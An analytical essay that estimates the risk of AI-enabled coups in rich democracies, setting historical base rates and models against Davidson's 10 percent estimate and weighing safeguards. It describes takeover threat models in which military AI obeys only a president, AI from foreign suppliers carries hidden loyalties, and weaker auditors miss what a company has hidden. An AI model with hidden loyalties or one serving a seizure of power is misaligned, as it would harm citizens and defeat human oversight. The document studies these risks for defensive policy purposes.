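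The critics mostly say the argument is missing steps. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power alone doesn't establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone predicting it has to explain why the available means of correction would fail. Forethought's explanation is that courts and legislatures rely on people to enforce their decisions, and that auditors with weaker AI might not detect what a company had hidden. But it illustrates this with invented presidents and executives, because there are no real cases to examine.

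Davidson himself raises a technical objection in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). Armies use hundreds of different systems, so secretly controlling all of them might be too complicated for a company. Contractors could notice flaws in the designs, and armed forces already look for foreign spies in their supply chains.

Hadshar told Qureshi in December 2025 that gradual changes may matter as much as deliberate seizures of power. *Extreme power concentration*, her career guide for 80,000 Hours, describes governments that depend on a few AI companies for revenue, and citizens who get their news and advice through those companies' systems. If gradual change is the main danger, a list of coups is the wrong source for a prior, and the slow takeovers in Venezuela and Turkey are closer comparisons.

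### What each protection depends on

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses Chile in 1973 as a precedent for a sudden takeover by AI itself, while noting that the Chilean coup was carried out entirely by people. That difference matters because the plotters depended on regiments, which would not move while General Prats commanded the army. Chile shows that an old democracy can fall quickly, but not that a few people could bring it down alone.

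AI most directly threatens the protection that comes from soldiers refusing to join a coup, as conscripts did in Algiers and commanders did in Spain and Brazil. An army would not have to be fully automated for this protection to fail. Davidson thinks controlling a tenth of the forces could be enough if the rest did nothing, which is roughly how the Greek colonels won in 1967. But the rest would still have weapons, and they might be quicker to fire on machines than on fellow soldiers. In 1920, Noske's officers refused to fight the Ehrhardt Brigade partly because its men were German troops.

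AI can make officials less likely to refuse orders even before it replaces any of them. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) studied six AI systems in countries ranging from the United States to China. It found that the people meant to oversee these systems often failed to follow the rules for doing so, which made the human check meaningless. Officials who approve whatever a computer recommends will not notice an order they should refuse.

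Strikes work because an economy needs its workers. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that gave way to a more democratic one after much of society stopped cooperating. Forethought warns that AI workers could make strikes useless, but that would take far more automation than a coup. Plotters might take a capital with a few thousand machines, but to keep the country running without its people they would have to automate power stations, hospitals, ports and farms. A plotter who moved before that was done would face the same problem as Kapp, who held Berlin but couldn't get the trams to run.

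The small gains from seizing power help protect rich democracies. Refusals contribute to this protection only indirectly, by keeping the odds of success low. In the invented example based on Przeworski's model, property owners in the rich country would not back a coup with a 60 percent chance of success, but they would back one with a chance above about 67 percent. If success brought them ten times the average income instead of three times, a 43 percent chance would be enough. AI could therefore remove this protection by improving the odds or increasing the gains, even if the country stayed just as rich.

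Forethought also compares AI with oil. A government that lives off taxes on a few AI companies has less need of prosperous citizens, like the governments of some oil states. The 1997 count left out the big oil states, so the record provides little evidence about a country like that.

**Norms.** The belief that elected civilians should command the army protects a democracy as long as the people with the weapons share it. Developers could train machines to act on this belief, but machines won't do so without that training. Forethought wants military AI to refuse illegal orders, and a system that did this reliably might be safer than an officer who waits to see which side is winning. It is hard to decide what such a system should do when a president and a court disagree about the law. The military systems of 2025 followed instructions, and their human operators were responsible for legal questions.

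**Allies.** AI changes less here, mainly because foreign allies gave little protection against a country's own army to begin with. It could do more harm by changing the great powers, since Boix found that income helped democracy most when all the great powers were democracies. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the hope that American-led democracies will stay ahead in AI and press other countries to reform, but points out that whoever controlled a superintelligent system could carry out "snap coups" inside those democracies.

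AI would also leave elections, courts and legislatures formally in place, but these institutions need someone to carry out their decisions. When South Korea's lawmakers voted to end martial law, soldiers who had already broken into the parliament building went home, whereas machines that obeyed only the president might have stayed.

### How much work have governments handed over?

As of late 2026, public evidence covered particular systems but did not show how much soldiers and officials had handed over to machines overall. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that drones capable of attacking on their own had pursued retreating fighters in Libya, though it did not establish that the drones had chosen their own targets. In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a program to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones and other vehicles within two years. A Pentagon directive on autonomous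 weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not ban weapons that select their own targets.

None of this comes close to replacing the troops a coup would need. Russia and Ukraine have used drones on an enormous scale, yet both still depend on hundreds of thousands of soldiers.

Governments have moved further in surveillance. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that democratic and authoritarian governments alike have sharply increased their spending on AI surveillance. Sania and colleagues found that governments had combined records collected for ordinary administration and used them for policing and political punishment. They also found that systems run directly by the executive, especially in the security services and the military, often escaped formal oversight, while responsibility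 for more scattered systems was so divided that nobody was accountable for them.

So far, AI has helped incumbents watch people more than it has helped anyone storm a parliament. This matters mainly for takeovers by incumbents.

### Why one might trust the record anyway

Forecasts that a new technology will upend politics have a poor record. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University examines why the worst predictions about generative AI in recent elections did not come true. Voters already had more information than they could absorb, campaigns had trouble reaching the people they wanted to reach, and existing loyalties mattered more than AI-generated content. These are good reasons to doubt that persuasion alone will let one leader take control of a country, but the essay assessed earlier systems than those of late 2026, and elections provide little evidence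 about the effects of automated force.

Rich democracies have also survived other changes in who can use force. Tanks, aircraft and electronic surveillance let small numbers of people do what once took many. American presidents have been able to order the use of nuclear weapons since 1945, and none has used that power against Congress, though it is hard to see how one could have. All of these technologies were in use during the 736 country-years without a breakdown.

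People also adapt their safeguards. In December 2022 the US Congress passed a law that states that the vice president has no power to reject electoral votes and makes it harder for members to challenge a state's result. Hadshar points out that people designing safeguards for AI can draw on centuries of thinking about checks and balances. In a similar spirit, Forethought proposes buying military AI from several suppliers, letting no single person command enough of it to seize power, and giving legislators and auditors the same tools as the executive. 80,000 Hours adds that competition could keep capable AI in many hands, and that progress may slow enough for other developers to catch up.

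The warnings could also do harm. A leader who believes his rivals will seize power with AI has a reason, or an excuse, to take control of the companies first.

### Why one might not

The record is a useful prior only if its causes persist, and nobody has managed to separate those causes. If democracies survived mainly because plotters needed too many other people, 736 years without a failure are almost no evidence about a plotter who doesn't need them.

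A forecaster who relied on the Cold War figures would have missed the takeovers in Venezuela and Turkey. Newer models may have a similar gap, since Treisman's model has no variable for the number of accomplices a plotter needs. That number had never changed enough to matter.

Adaptation also takes time. Congress passed the law on electoral votes almost two years after the attack on the Capitol, even with a very public failure to learn from. AI companies often use new systems internally for months before releasing them, and Forethought expects those months to matter more if AI begins to speed up its own development. Oversight bodies might then be regulating systems far weaker than the ones companies already use internally. Forethought also expects job losses and conflict with rival powers, which could make voters and officers more willing to accept emergency rule.

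### How much would the risk have to rise?

Davidson told AXRP that he would put the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 percent, a figure he called "very made up". He reached it by treating several steps as likely and a couple as roughly 40 percent likely each, which multiply to 16 percent. He thought the risk might be higher, since a company and a president offer separate routes. He gave no time limit, but another interview with him, rebroadcast as The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, gives 10 percent over the next 30 years.

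A 10 percent chance over ten years equals about 1.05 percent a year, because 0.9895 to the tenth power is about 0.9. The same chance spread over thirty years equals about 0.35 percent a year. The table shows how many times larger these annual rates are than several starting figures from the historical record.

| Starting risk per year | Source | Ten-year risk if nothing changes | Rise needed for 10 percent in ten years | Rise needed for 10 percent in thirty years |
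|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 percent | Treisman's estimate for the United States, using Polity | 0.4 percent | 26 times | 9 times |
| 0.07 percent | No breakdowns in 736 years, Jeffreys prior | 0.7 percent | 15 times | 5 times |
| 0.14 percent | No breakdowns in 736 years, Laplace's rule | 1.4 percent | 7.5 times | 2.5 times |
| 0.22 percent | Five breakdowns of any kind above the line, 1950–2024 | 2.2 percent | 5 times | 1.6 times |

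The last row includes incumbent takeovers because a head of state is one of the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup. Including them cuts the required factor from fifteen to five, before accounting for any effect of AI.

A higher success rate alone could not raise the risk to 10 percent over ten years. The rate of attempted coups and self-coups in rich democracies, including failures, has been about 0.4 percent a year. Even if every attempt succeeded, the ten-year risk would be only about 4 percent. To reach 10 percent, attempts would also have to become at least two and a half times as common. That could happen if plotters needed fewer accomplices and so feared exposure less, or if company executives, who do not appear in the lists of past coups, began to attempt them. Davidson doubts that most executives would do so.

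A constant factor is also an odd way to describe the risk, which would rise mainly after machines became able to replace soldiers and officials. Suppose there is a one in three chance that they become able to early in the decade, and that otherwise the risk stays at 0.07 percent a year. For the overall risk over the decade to be 10 percent, the chance of a takeover if such machines exist must be about 29 percent, or 27 percent if the yearly risk otherwise stays at 0.14 percent. If the chance of such machines is only one in ten, a 10 percent overall risk requires a takeover to be almost certain once they exist.

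The starting figure barely affects the answer, so most of the disagreement must be about AI. To accept a fifteenfold rise, a reader has to believe that, within about ten years:

- machines will be able to do the work of the people who have refused in the past;
- a government or army will give them that work without adequate safeguards;
- someone in a position to exploit this will try;
- rival AI developers, loyal troops and the public will fail to stop it.

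If each of these has a 60 percent chance, given that the ones before it have happened, the chance of all of them happening is 13 percent. If each has a 30 percent chance, the result is 0.8 percent, about the same as the estimate from the historical record without AI.

### The United States and Europe

Several of these steps are more plausible in the United States. Forethought noted in 2025 that only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had ever led a well-known test of scientific knowledge. Two are American, and the third is based in London but has an American owner. The president commands the armed forces, and Congress can remove him only through impeachment and a two-thirds vote of the Senate. A sitting president has also recently tried to stay in office after losing an election. But the states run elections, and the leading AI companies compete with each other and with well-funded rivals.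 That competition makes exclusive access harder to keep.

Most European heads of government can lose office through a simple majority vote in parliament. Finland, Norway, Austria and Greece still draft soldiers, so their armies include many people who, like the French conscripts of 1961, mainly want to go home. European leaders are also less likely to get exclusive access to the best AI, because their governments buy much of it from American companies. But AI bought from abroad could have a hidden loyalty to someone there. The EU's AI Act of 2024 restricts some police uses of AI but exempts systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes.

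In Europe, a gradual seizure of power may be a bigger concern than a coup. Forethought argues that governments often hold legal powers they lack the staff to use fully, and that cheap AI labor would let a leader investigate every opponent's taxes or permits. Hungary's government used ordinary officials to weaken its opponents over many years, and AI would have made that work cheaper.

Anyone forecasting for Europe also has to specify whether they mean one country or all of them. The method behind the 0.07 percent figure gives about a 15 percent chance that at least one of the EU's 27 members loses its democracy within ten years, even without AI. A 10 percent forecast for the whole EU would therefore be below the rate the record implies, while a 10 percent forecast for France alone would require the same fifteenfold rise in risk as one for the United States. This calculation assumes that the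 risks in each country are independent, as they mostly were in the past. If several European armies bought their AI from one supplier, a hidden loyalty in that AI could affect all of them at once.
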